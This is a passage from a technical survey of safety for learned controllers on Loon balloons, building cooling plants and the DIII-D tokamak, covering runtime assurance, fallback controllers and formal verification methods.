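Loon, a sister company of Google, flew balloons about 20 km up to provide mobile internet in remote areas. The balloons had solar panels and batteries but no propellers. The documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, an open simulator of such flights, explains how the balloons steer. Pumping air into the outer envelope makes the balloon heavier, so it sinks. Letting air out makes it rise and takes almost no energy. The controller moves the balloon between layers where the wind blows in different directions and tries to keep it within 50 km of a chosen point on the ground.

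The state of this system includes the wind at every altitude the balloon could reach. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes that Loon observed the wind only at the balloon and in its wake. Weather forecasts covered the rest, but they were not always accurate. Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, developed the learned controller with Marc Bellemare's team at Google, and they published it in *Nature* that year.

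According to *How to Drive a Balloon*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, the system combined forecasts with measurements from the balloon and its neighbours by means of a Gaussian process. This statistical method assumes that errors at nearby points are similar. If the forecast is wrong at one altitude, it is probably wrong in much the same way just above, but the error reveals little about a layer far away. With a single exact measurement, the method reduces to

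estimate = forecast + ρ · (measured wind − forecast at the balloon)
uncertainty = s · √(1 − ρ²)

where s is the typical forecast error and ρ is the correlation between the errors at the two altitudes. Suppose that s is 5 m/s and the balloon measures a wind 4 m/s stronger than forecast (invented figures). For a nearby layer with ρ = 0.8, the estimate rises by 3.2 m/s and the uncertainty falls to 3 m/s. For a distant layer with ρ = 0.1, the estimate rises by only 0.4 m/s and the uncertainty stays close to 5 m/s.

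The policy received both the wind estimates and their uncertainty, which together are a compact form of the belief that a controller of a partially observable system ideally maintains. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) describes the same arrangement in the open simulator. The network had no memory, but the wind estimates carried information from past measurements.

None of the tokamak policies described so far received anything similar. When a magnetic sensor was missing on DIII-D, the shape policy received an average value with no indication that it was a substitute. A balloon policy can distinguish a favourable wind that the balloon has just measured from one that is only forecast, and it can learn when a detour to check is worthwhile. In *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, a commentary published with the *Nature* paper, Osprey notes that balloons that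 explore more are more likely to find suitable winds, but use battery power that other tasks may need. The uncertainty is itself an estimate, and if the assumed correlations are too strong, the policy will rely too heavily on the forecast.

The group trained the policy on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. They added random noise to historical wind records to cover the range of plausible winds, much as Degrave's group varied the hidden properties of the plasma. The reward was highest within 50 km of the target and halved with every further 100 km. For each action (up, down or stay), the network estimated the distribution of future rewards, not just the average.

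### Thirty-nine days over the Pacific

The learned controller first steered a real balloon over Peru in July 2019. It kept the balloon closer to the target than a second balloon nearby, which was steered by StationSeeker, Loon's conventional controller. Candido acknowledges that one pair of balloons is weak evidence. The team then ran a larger trial on the equator in the Pacific, where StationSeeker already performed very well. Over 39 days, a newer version of the learned controller steered a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours.

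*How to Drive a Balloon* reports that the learned controller stayed in range 7 per cent more often than StationSeeker in real flights and used 4 watts less power. If that means percentage points, the gain is about 1 hour 40 minutes a day. AI Business quotes a larger difference from the *Nature* paper: the learned controller was in range 55.1 per cent of the time and StationSeeker 40.5 per cent, a difference of 3.5 hours a day. Those figures are probably averages over simulated flights, many in more difficult winds, rather than results from the real flights.

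StationSeeker headed straight for the target, often overshot it and had to turn back, while the learned policy stayed anywhere within range and moved as little as possible. Greaves and Castro note that learned policies can also find creative ways to save energy, such as descending in the afternoon, when solar panels can power the pump, and rising again at night using almost no energy.

Staying near the edge of the target area can also be a fault. A thesis on a different type of balloon, *Machine Learning Methods for Planning and Control of Stratospheric Balloons*, found that policies could earn more reward by flying around the target than through it. Those policies did worse in winds they had not trained on, and the remedy was a reward that favoured the centre.

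Balloons near one site share the same weather, so the trial sampled only 39 days of wind at one place. Its three thousand hours are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, though still a far longer record than tokamak shots, which last seconds. Osprey points out that unusual disturbances from higher latitudes reached the tropics during the flights and probably helped the balloons stay in range. Winds elsewhere may offer less choice of direction, and Osprey expects that the system might struggle there. Loon later used the controller in its normal operations, and Candido says the change went quickly and smoothly, with gains on almost every measure. Loon stopped flying the balloons in 2021 for commercial reasons.

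### What the balloon policy did not control

Candido writes that a "safety assurance layer" surrounded the network, but gives no details. The simulator's documentation lists the dangers such a layer must handle: running out of power, flying too low, and too much or too little pressure in the envelope. According to the documentation, the layer protects only partly against each, and a balloon can still fail in extreme conditions.

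Loon's patent application, *Systems and Methods for Navigating Aerial Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, Gendron-Bellemare and Gong, 2021), describes a design in which a policy qualifies for operational use only if its training score reaches a threshold. The network then selects a direction of movement, and a separate flight computer converts it into commands for the equipment. The balloon can also carry a unit that cuts the envelope to end the flight. A tokamak has no equivalent safeguard, since ending a run abruptly is one of the main dangers there.

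*Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021) reports that flight engineers also supervised the automated fleet around the clock. They had time to notice a problem. Stratospheric winds can exceed 100 km/h, but even at that speed a balloon above its target takes half an hour to drift out of range. Drifting out of range interrupts service until the balloon finds a wind back, but it does not cause an accident.

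A slow system also gives the controller time to plan during operation. Candido argued that searching for the best plan during a balloon flight was impractical, since three choices at each of 960 steps give 3⁹⁶⁰ possible sequences. Training a policy moved most of the computation to before the flight. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) challenges that view with a method in which the controller uses a model to improve a whole plan, carries out only the first part, and then plans again with new measurements. In the simulator, this method beat Loon's learned policy by up to 24 per cent, and frequent replanning made up for much of the error in the forecasts. The result still needs a test in real winds, but it weakens the claim that hidden winds require a learned policy. On DIII-D, by contrast, planning during the shot was too slow for the control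 cycle.

### Learning on the cooling plant itself

A large building's cooling plant chills water, circulates it to the air-conditioning units and releases the collected heat outdoors. A conventional rule-based controller decides which machines run and sets their target temperatures, pressures and flows. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues let a learned controller make these decisions at two plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers were from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplied the conventional controllers.

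The group had no accurate simulator of either plant, so the controller learned from the plants' records and from its own decisions on the real equipment. Its core was an ensemble of ten neural networks, which the group retrained every day. Each network took 50 sensor readings and a proposed set of 12 commands, and predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 monitored quantities would reach.

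Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of commands that satisfied 59 constraints on the commands themselves. Ordinary code could guarantee those constraints because it knew every command before sending it. The 24 constraints on temperatures and other readings depended on the future, so the controller could only predict whether a command would respect them. It kept a command only if

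μ + α·σ ≤ u

where μ is the ensemble's average prediction, σ is the spread of the ten predictions and u is the limit. The group set α to 1. From the remaining commands, the controller normally chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use plus its own spread. This example uses invented figures and a water temperature limit of 45°F (7.2°C):

| Command | Predicted peak temperature | Predicted power | Result |
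|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.8 ± 0.4°F | 410 ± 5 kW | Allowed, score 415 |
| B | 44.6 ± 0.6°F | 395 ± 5 kW | Rejected, could reach 45.2°F |
| C | 44.5 ± 0.3°F | 400 ± 20 kW | Allowed, score 420 |

The cooling controller chooses A, although B and C have lower predicted power. The balloon policy learned from experience how to handle uncertainty, whereas the cooling controller's designers wrote the rule themselves. An engineer can make the cooling controller more cautious by changing α, without retraining it.

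The margin is fairly thin. If σ measured the prediction error accurately and the errors were Gaussian, a command at the edge of what the rule allows would break the limit about 16 per cent of the time. The ten networks can also all be wrong in the same way. A search through 100,000 commands then tends to pick commands whose energy use the networks underestimate. The tearing predictor on DIII-D carries the same risk.

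On a cooling plant, however, such a mistake corrects itself, because the controller tries the command, the meters record the actual energy use, and the next day's training includes the result. The controller also experimented deliberately in 5 per cent of decisions, picking at random from the allowed commands but favouring those that looked both promising and uncertain. A tokamak operator can't collect data on disruptions as freely.

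### Plenty of data with little information

The plants had less than a year of past records, and many of the commands in them hardly varied because the conventional controller always followed the same rules. Networks trained on these records predicted energy use well, but their predictions often didn't change when the group changed the commands. Such a network can be useless for choosing between commands even if its average error is small.

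Luo and colleagues found the problem by testing the networks against known physics. For example, two chillers use more power than one at a low cooling load of about 200 tons (700 kW), but less at 800 tons. The group collected a few dozen such relationships and checked whether each network's predictions changed in the right direction and by about the right amount. They came to rely mainly on these tests, and less on prediction error, when deciding whether to install a new network.

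To fix the fault, they cut the inputs from 176 sensor readings to 50, used separate groups of inputs for different predictions, and trained only on data from the learned controller's operation, discarding about ten times as much data from the conventional controller. This left them with few examples, because a decision every five minutes gives only 288 a day, while TCV's magnetic controller makes that many in 29 milliseconds.

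The group also used hand-written rules, rather than the networks, to set the number of running chillers. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once in two hours, so turning one off safely required a forecast of the cooling load for the next two hours, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The learned part of the controller chose the other commands.

### Faulty sensors and water that is too warm

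The sensor data had missing values, physically impossible readings, sudden jumps, readings stuck at one value, and values in the wrong units. Automatic checks caught many of these faults during operation. When a reading was briefly missing, the software filled the gap with an earlier value. People found other faults only by watching the controller closely, or after the plant had switched it off.

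Temperature sensors also drifted. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor in the supply pipe. The limit of 45°F applied to the main sensor. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F and saved energy. Luo and colleagues present this as learned correction for a miscalibrated sensor, which is right if the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor read low, the water was really at 47°F and the controller had passed the error on to the building, as feedback does with a biased sensor on a tokamak. The controller could not tell the two cases apart, but here the error would only have made the building somewhat less comfortable.

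The chillers changed too. Scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. No sensor measures the dirt directly. Daily retraining can follow slow changes like this, but a cleaning or a sensor recalibration makes the older data abruptly out of date.

### Savings, violations and the way back

The conventional controller stayed in place alongside the learned one, which sent recommendations that the plant accepted only after an operator had switched on AI control. The building's management system ran its own safety checks and could change a command before passing it to the equipment. Control went back to the conventional rules automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no acceptable command. The researchers and the building-management provider could also switch off AI control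 at any time. After any of these events, someone at Trane had to turn it back on by hand.

Each site's trial lasted three months, and the learned and conventional controllers usually ran the plant on alternate days. The group excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller saved about 9 per cent of the energy on the campus and 13 per cent at the other site. This matched comparison is good evidence that the savings were real, as is the fact that Trane had tuned the conventional rules beforehand. The savings were smaller in hot weather with heavy loads, when the machines ran near full capacity and there was little to optimise.

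The learned controller stayed within its constraints most of the time and violated them about as often as the conventional controller did. Some constraints were so strict that both controllers violated them. Luo and colleagues don't report how often control reverted to the fallback or how often people intervened, so the fallback's success rate is unknown.

They do describe some of the interventions. Building managers had never had to write every limit in mathematical form, and the limits sometimes contradicted one another, leaving no allowed command. In other cases, the written limits barred the learned controller from actions that the conventional controller took. The group and Trane then relaxed those limits. This was often sensible, but it means that a real plant's constraint list is partly a product of trial and error. In a tokamak, operators might have discovered some of the missing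 limits through damage.

### Later evidence from data centres

There is little published evidence of later deployments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats Luo's work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's own data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes this. Luo and colleagues, however, say the algorithm used there is similar to theirs.

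*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites the best recent figure, energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a production data centre, which Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 for a policy trained on past records. It also notes that Google's well-known 2016 claim of a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Percentages from different sites aren't directly comparable, since savings depend heavily on how well the old controller worked.

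*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. One safety method it describes first trains the policy to imitate an existing controller, then corrects unsafe commands before they reach the equipment. This method reduced temperature violations much more than adding penalties to the reward did.

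Other groups are still preparing for real equipment. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes testing commands in a digital twin, a simulator that follows a particular data centre, before they take effect. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes four stages for liquid cooling: simulation with safety rules, a small physical test plant, "shadow mode", and supervised control of non-critical equipment. In shadow mode, the policy receives live readings, and the software records its commands without carrying them out. This is safe and can reveal bad decisions, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to them.

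### What the extra time changes

| System | Time between decisions | If the learned controller stops |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma position and shape on TCV | 0.1 ms | Another controller must take over almost at once |
| Plasma rotation on DIII-D | 20 ms | Operators can hold the last heating settings for a short time |
| Loon balloon | Minutes | The balloon can hold its altitude and drift |
| Cooling plant | 5 minutes | The conventional controller resumes |

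Luo's group allowed one minute to compute each decision, more than a million times the 0.05 ms available to the network on TCV. In that minute, ordinary software can check thousands of commands, compare sensors and reject implausible readings. Delay also no longer causes instability, because a reading a few seconds old is almost as good as a new one.

Most importantly, both systems have a default that is safe for a while. A cooling plant doesn't become unstable when its controller stops, and the conventional rules can take over from almost any condition, so the designers could accept a controller that was sometimes wrong and even let it experiment. By contrast, a safeguard on a tokamak has to detect a failure within milliseconds and hand over to a backup controller that can already control that particular plasma.

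Even in slow systems, some commands are hard to reverse. Turning off a chiller commits the plant for two hours. A balloon that uses too much power early in the night may be unable to manoeuvre before dawn, and by the time the problem is obvious, the safe option may no longer be available. Checking only the current reading would miss this kind of mistake, so the software has to predict the effects of its commands, using a model that may be wrong.

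Slower systems still have hidden state. More time lets a controller collect more readings, but a balloon can't measure the wind in places it hasn't visited, and waiting won't reveal which of two disagreeing thermometers is right. The gap between simulation and reality also remains, both in the balloon's artificial winds and in cooling networks whose predictions didn't depend on the commands. But because these systems are slow, people have more chances to notice and correct such errors before they do harm.

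Rare conditions may even be harder to test on a slow system. The tropical winds that Loon relied on reverse about every 14 months, so a 39-day trial covers only a small part of the cycle. Both cooling trials ran while the weather was turning warmer or cooler, and testing a controller in the next heat wave means waiting a year. Tokamak operators can repeat an unusual plasma several times in a day if they are willing to risk the machine.

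## Software that checks a learned controller: PACMAN on DIII-D

PACMAN (Prediction and Control Using Machine Learning) checks learned controllers on DIII-D, much as conventional software did in the cooling plants. The cooling plants' software had up to a minute to check each decision, but PACMAN has to finish within milliseconds. Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory built it. Most learned tools for fusion machines had run as stand-alone demonstrations, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). PACMAN gives these tools shared inputs and a shared set of limits. One of the controllers it runs is the microwave-steering rule that acts on predicted tearing risk.

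### One command through four blocks

PACMAN has four blocks, called input, model, controller and output. In DIII-D shot 204975, it ran a reinforcement-learning policy that set the plasma's heating. The policy had to follow a target for the normalised pressure βₙ and create an internal transport barrier, a layer inside the plasma that slows heat loss from the core and so keeps it hotter.

The input block collects the profiles of electron temperature and q, along with the present heating powers. From the q profile, the software computes the magnetic shear

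s = 2·(ψ/q)·dq/dψ

where ψ runs from 0 at the plasma's centre to 1 at its edge. The shear measures how quickly the twist of the field lines changes from one magnetic surface to the next. The software also adds up the power of the individual beams to get two totals, one for heating near the centre and one for heating further out.

In the model block, one network estimates the state of the barrier and uses that estimate to choose one of three policy networks. The chosen network outputs a total power for the central beams, a total for the outer beams and a power for the microwaves. DIII-D's beam software doesn't accept the two beam totals, so the controller block converts them into a power for each beam.

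The output block then checks whether another controller has sent a conflicting command for the same equipment. It changes any command outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, then passes the result to the lower-level programs that operate the beams and microwaves. The cycle repeats every 50 ms, and the networks use 0.8 ms of it.

PACMAN's developers describe five experiments:

| Task | What chooses the command | Actuator | Cycle needed | Model's run time |
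|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and transport barrier | Learned policy | Beams, microwaves | 50 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Avoiding tearing | Fixed thresholds on a learned prediction | Microwave mirrors | Under 10 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Predicting bursts from the plasma's edge | A separate program | None directly | 2 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Suppressing waves driven by fast particles | Proportional rule on a learned detector | Beams | About 5 ms | 0.65 ms |
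| Rotation and density profiles | Optimiser with a learned model | Beam power and torque, microwaves, gas | 20 ms | 15 ms |

Only the first controller in this list was fully learned. In the others, a network predicts or describes the plasma, and a rule or calculation that engineers can inspect sets the command. For example, the controller for fast-particle waves changes the beam power by the difference between the target and detected wave strength, multiplied by a constant that an operator can adjust. PACMAN has also run four controllers not listed here, two of them trained by reinforcement learning.

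The profile controller is slow because it solves an optimisation problem in every cycle. A network first takes 4 ms to compress the measured profiles into about ten numbers that behave nearly linearly. The optimiser then takes up to 10 ms to find the best commands. Its search includes the hardware limits, so it can plan around them, whereas a policy trained without those limits can only have its commands clipped afterwards.

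### Failed inputs and conflicting commands

If an input or a model reports an error, every controller that depends on it stops computing commands, so that no controller acts on data the software has flagged as bad.

It works only if something upstream has detected the error. Many of PACMAN's profiles come from RTCAKENN, whose output stayed plausible in shot 195928 despite corrupted inputs, so a later check may not detect the error. A sensor that reads 15 per cent low throughout a shot might also fail to trigger an alarm, since each reading could be normal for some plasma.

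The output block also handles conflicts cautiously. If two controllers send conflicting commands for one actuator, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. For example, if the wave controller commands less beam power while the profile controller commands more, PACMAN blocks both commands, even if one is urgent and the other is a minor correction. PACMAN's developers call this approach naive and suggest that one controller could later set a base level of power while another adds small changes. For now they keep the controllers separate, accepting that this may limit more integrated control.

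The conflict check also compares commands, not their effects. One controller could raise the beam power while another raised the microwave power. Each command would be within its range and the two would not conflict over equipment, but together they could heat the plasma too much.

### What a clamp does not limit

Cutting a command back to a permitted range is called clamping:

sent = min(highest allowed, max(lowest allowed, requested))

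PACMAN clamps the voltages on the gas valves, the beam and microwave powers, the angles of the microwave mirrors and the currents in a set of small correction coils. If the allowed range for a power is 2 to 10 MW, a request for 14 MW becomes 10 MW, and one for 7 MW passes unchanged. Many of these limits also exist in lower levels of DIII-D's control system. Repeating them takes little work and protects against a mistake in one place.

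A clamp is very reliable at what it does, because a few lines of code enforce it whatever the network requests. But it limits each command separately and doesn't limit the state that a series of permitted commands produces. Take a plasma whose stored heat W follows

dW/dt = P − W/τ

where P is the heating power and τ is the time the plasma takes to lose its heat. The numbers here are invented. The plasma must stay below 1.2 MJ, τ is 0.1 seconds, and the beams are clamped at 10 MW. The stored heat then levels off at P·τ = 1.0 MJ at most, so the clamp appears to protect the plasma.

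Now the plasma begins to hold its heat better, and τ rises to 0.15 seconds. No sensor measures τ directly. The controller keeps sending 10 MW, but the stored heat now climbs toward 1.5 MJ and passes the limit after 77 ms. With a 20 ms cycle, the controller sends about four commands in that time, all of them permitted. A clamp at 8 MW would have prevented this, but it would also cut the stored heat by a fifth in the ordinary plasma, where 10 MW was safe.

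A clamp can also block the right command, as the lower limit on beam power did when the most cautious policy ran in the tearing experiment.

### When doing nothing is more dangerous

PACMAN's developers concede that stopping a controller after an error can be more dangerous than letting it issue a bad command. In the heating example, suppose the temperature measurement fails just as τ rises. The controller stops, and if the beams stay at their last setting, the plasma still passes 1.2 MJ. A crude rule that ignored the missing measurement and cut the beams to 6 MW would bring the plasma to 0.9 MJ. Even if that cut were quite wrong for the experiment, it could be safer than no command.

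In another plasma, the same cut could cause a sudden loss of confinement, so no single default suits every shot. The developers suggest that PACMAN could later start a prepared rampdown instead of just stopping, though a rampdown can itself end in a disruption. A controller could also keep operating with damaged equipment. A fusion power plant could hardly run continuously if its controllers stopped every time a sensor failed. *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, 2026) argues that sensors and actuators in such a plant are likely to degrade under neutron bombardment, and describes machine learning designed to tolerate these failures.

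PACMAN's developers say it is also too slow for vertical displacement events, in which the plasma moves up or down into the wall, because these can develop in less than a millisecond. Rothstein told Nuclear News that the whole framework typically takes about 20 ms. Even a 1 ms cycle would be too slow for a plasma as unstable as TCV's most elongated one. PACMAN's checks therefore cover slower tasks such as heating and fuelling. A learned magnetic controller like the one on TCV would need safeguards inside its own, much faster loop.

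### A monitor and a trusted fallback

Aircraft engineers have a more general design for this problem, called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a filter between a controller that nobody has fully verified and the machine it controls. In one version, the simplex architecture, a monitor watches the system while the unverified controller runs it. If the system is about to break a limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified in advance.

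The filter doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can replace a neural network without verifying the filter again. This would suit PACMAN, whose users regularly swap models. PACMAN already separates its limits from its models, but its developers describe no backup controller that takes over when a learned one fails. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the simplex design where complete verification of a learned system is infeasible, using tests to set the monitor's thresholds.

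The design requires that the monitor can detect danger from the sensors it has and that the fallback can still recover when it takes over.

Hobbs's group illustrates the second requirement with a car driving toward a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not broken the rule against hitting it, but no driver could now avoid doing so. If the brakes can slow the car by at most a, the highest safe speed at distance d is

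v = √(2·a·d)

A car that can brake at 8 m/s² and has 50 m left can stop from at most 28 m/s, or about 100 km/h. The monitor has to switch to the backup controller before the car exceeds this speed, so it needs to know the car's position and speed and what the brakes can do. Such a limit is hard to compute for a complicated machine. One remedy is to simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during operation, each time from the current state, and switch while the simulation still ends safely.

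*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of this kind for drones. At each check, the monitor switches to the safe controller if the worst possible commands could take the drone out of the safe region within twice the interval between checks. The safe controller returns control only after the drone is well inside the safe region again, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

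The battery rule is the simplest case. Suppose landing needs at most 10 per cent of the charge, and the worst possible commands could use another 3 per cent before the monitor can act (invented figures). The safe controller then lands the drone as soon as the charge falls below 13 per cent.

On a test course, the fast controller alone took 10 seconds and could hit obstacles. The safe controller alone took 24 seconds, and the two together took 14. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the safe controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had signaled the switch, but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough. About one rescue in four failed this way, even though Desai and colleagues had proved the switching logic correct. Their proof holds only if programs run on time, which an ordinary operating system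 doesn't guarantee. They believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes.

### Runtime assurance in a fighter jet

In May 2016, a runtime safeguard called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System saved an F-16 student pilot who had lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

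According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers prioritized "do no harm" and "do not interfere" over preventing collisions. One pilot had said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Like PACMAN, the system stays inactive when a subsystem it relies on has failed, but on an aircraft a trained pilot is normally still in control.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of a newer system that intervenes gradually. Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre now, a level U-turn. It finds the smallest margin h to any limit along that path and mixes the two commands:

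command = (1 − λ)·pilot + λ·backup, with λ = e^(−β·h)

The constant β sets how early the system steps in. When β·h is 3, the backup contributes 5 per cent of the command. At 0.7 it contributes half, and when the margin h is zero it has full control.

In September 2024, the group tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. A human pilot tried to break the limits in 14 planned tests over five flights, and the group counts all 14 as successes. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them.

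A simple clamp on the command was nearly enough to limit the force on the pilot. In the group's model, the force follows the command with a short lag and never overshoots it, so limiting the command also limits the force. In flight, the measured force exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. Limiting altitude requires the system to look ahead, because the aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot stops commanding a climb. The stored heat of a plasma is like altitude in that it depends on past commands as well as the present one.

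The flights are good evidence that a runtime safeguard can keep a fast machine within its limits and doesn't need to take over most of the time. Fourteen planned tests can't establish a low failure rate, and no neural network flew the aircraft, although the filter doesn't depend on the source of the commands. The more important difference from a tokamak is that the aircraft's instruments measure its altitude, position, angles and speed. Guardrails could predict the backup manoeuvre with an eight-variable model that treated the jet as a point and ignored the wind.

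### A handover in two milliseconds

The monitors in these systems are meant to have reliable information about the state. Desai and colleagues, for instance, assume that the drone's state estimates are trustworthy and accurate within known bounds. A monitor on a tokamak, however, has to work with the same incomplete measurements as the controller it supervises, and may have very little time to do so.

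The timeline below follows a vertical instability after a learned controller stops correcting it. The plasma starts 1 mm off centre. The monitor can distinguish a displacement from normal noise once it reaches 3 mm, then waits for three more readings, 0.1 ms apart, to confirm it. The fallback's voltages take another 0.5 ms to have an effect. Beyond 20 mm, the coils are too weak to bring the plasma back. The figures are all invented except the first growth rate, which is that of TCV's most elongated plasma.

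| Event | Growth rate 1,400 per second | Growth rate 2,800 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement stands out from noise | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Monitor confirms it and switches | 1.1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Fallback takes effect | 1.6 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Recovery becomes impossible | 2.1 ms | 1.1 ms |

At the lower rate, the fallback succeeds with half a millisecond to spare. At the higher rate, it acts just too late, even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed. The growth rate is part of the hidden state and can rise sharply, as it did in the failed rampdown of TCV shot 81751. A monitor that assumed 1,400 per second would have wrongly predicted that the coils could rescue the plasma.

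Setting the alarm earlier also risks more false alarms. Suppose noise alone pushes one reading in a million past the threshold. At 10,000 readings a second, a monitor that reacted to single readings would raise a false alarm about once in 100 seconds of plasma, or once every 50 two-second shots. Waiting for confirmation removes most false alarms, but takes 0.3 ms of the 1.4 ms between the first visible sign and the point of no return. Test pilots judged that a ground-collision system would not be a nuisance if it waited until 1.5 seconds remained, which is about a thousand times as long as that 1.4 ms window.

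Vertical position is easy to measure, but the danger of tearing may not show in any single reading before the instability begins, so a monitor that acts early has to use a prediction. The fast predictors are currently learned, so the monitor would no longer be a simple program that engineers had verified, and it could miss the same events as the controller. The tearing predictor on DIII-D gave no warning in two unstable shots, and a monitor relying on it would not have overridden the learned controller. If the monitor and controller both take their profiles from RTCAKENN, one false profile can cause errors in both.

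Choosing a fallback is just as difficult. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller that turns a small satellite in orbit. Their "Safety Cage" switches the controller off if the satellite's data fall outside preset limits, leaving the satellite in a safe idle state. The control loop runs once a second, and a satellite can idle without falling out of orbit. Vehicles that can't stop need some other safe condition to return to. An aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it clear of others.

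A tokamak's closest equivalent is a modest, steady plasma that a conventional controller is known to hold. But the fallback controller has to reach that state from whatever plasma the learned controller leaves, which may already be close to a limit. It also needs its own estimate of the hidden state when it takes over. A Kalman filter started then would need several readings to settle, so the fallback's estimator should run throughout the shot and receive the commands that the learned controller actually sends.

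Engineers may not be able to verify such a fallback in advance for every plasma it might have to take over. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that verification, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In its case study of groups of F-16s, the aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. For a plasma, the checking program would have to predict the effect of each proposed recovery from an uncertain starting state, and do so while recovery was still possible.

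## What can be proved or tested before a controller is trusted

Runtime assurance needs a fallback controller that engineers have checked in advance, and an operator would like the learned controller to be checked in advance too. Engineers can try to prove a theorem about a mathematical model of the system, or run the controller many times and count the failures.

### What a proof covers

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define safety for a system that a neural network controls in discrete steps. In one step of length δ, the state changes from x to

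x′ = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here u(x) is the network's command, B describes how commands act on the system, and F is what the system would do without them. The disturbance ε can take any value within a stated bound. A safety proof shows that the state stays out of the unsafe region at every step up to a chosen horizon, for every starting state in a chosen set and every allowed sequence of disturbances.

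A theorem can cover all of the infinitely many starting states in a chosen set, whereas any number of simulation runs leaves most of them untried. But the theorem holds only for that set and for the chosen bound, horizon and equations.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, a 2024 paper, separates this closed-loop problem from the open-loop one, which concerns only the network's inputs and outputs and is usually easier. An open-loop proof could show that a policy never requests more than 10 MW of heating, but neither that proof nor a clamp on the output would show that 10 MW is safe for the plasma.

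### Reachability on a small example

Reachability analysis computes, for each step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. This example borrows its growth factor, 1.15 per 0.1 ms step, from TCV's most elongated plasma. The other figures are invented. The plasma's vertical displacement z, in millimetres, follows

z′ = 1.15·z − u + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1

The controller commands u = 0.65·z, up to a limit of 0.7 in either direction. A network with two neurons can compute this rule exactly. The plasma starts anywhere within 1 mm of the midplane.

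In that range the limit on u has no effect, and the equation simplifies to z′ = 0.5·z + w. The displacement is at most 0.6 mm after one step, 0.4 mm after two and 0.3 mm after three.

A verification program usually can't simplify the equations like this, because a real network has hundreds of neurons. If it bounds the plasma's motion and the network's command separately, 1.15·z lies between −1.15 and 1.15, and u between −0.65 and 0.65. In the worst combination, the displacement is 1.9 mm after one step and 3 mm after two. These bounds are valid but useless, because they include a plasma far above the midplane with a controller that responds as if it were far below.

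The program can do better by splitting the starting range into four half-millimetre pieces. If the plasma starts between 0.5 and 1 mm, 1.15·z lies between 0.575 and 1.15 and u between 0.325 and 0.65, so the next displacement lies between −0.175 and 0.925 mm. Repeating this for the other three pieces shows that every plasma that starts within 1 mm is within 0.925 mm one step later. This is inside the starting range, so the same argument applies at every later step and the plasma never leaves that range, which a split into only two pieces would not have been enough to prove.

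Cutting each of 12 variables into four pieces would produce about 17 million boxes. CLIPPER, an algorithm developed by Akinwande and colleagues, therefore splits where the estimated improvement is largest. It can also keep formulas that link each state to earlier ones, which rules out many impossible combinations.

No method, including splitting, could prove safety for a starting range of 5 mm, because beyond 4 mm the worst disturbance pushes the plasma outward faster than the limited command can pull it back.

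### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Another kind of proof avoids following the state step by step. The engineer looks for a function of the state, called a barrier function h, that is at least zero for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the general condition. In its simplest form, every safe state must have an available command for which

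dh/dt ≥ −a·h

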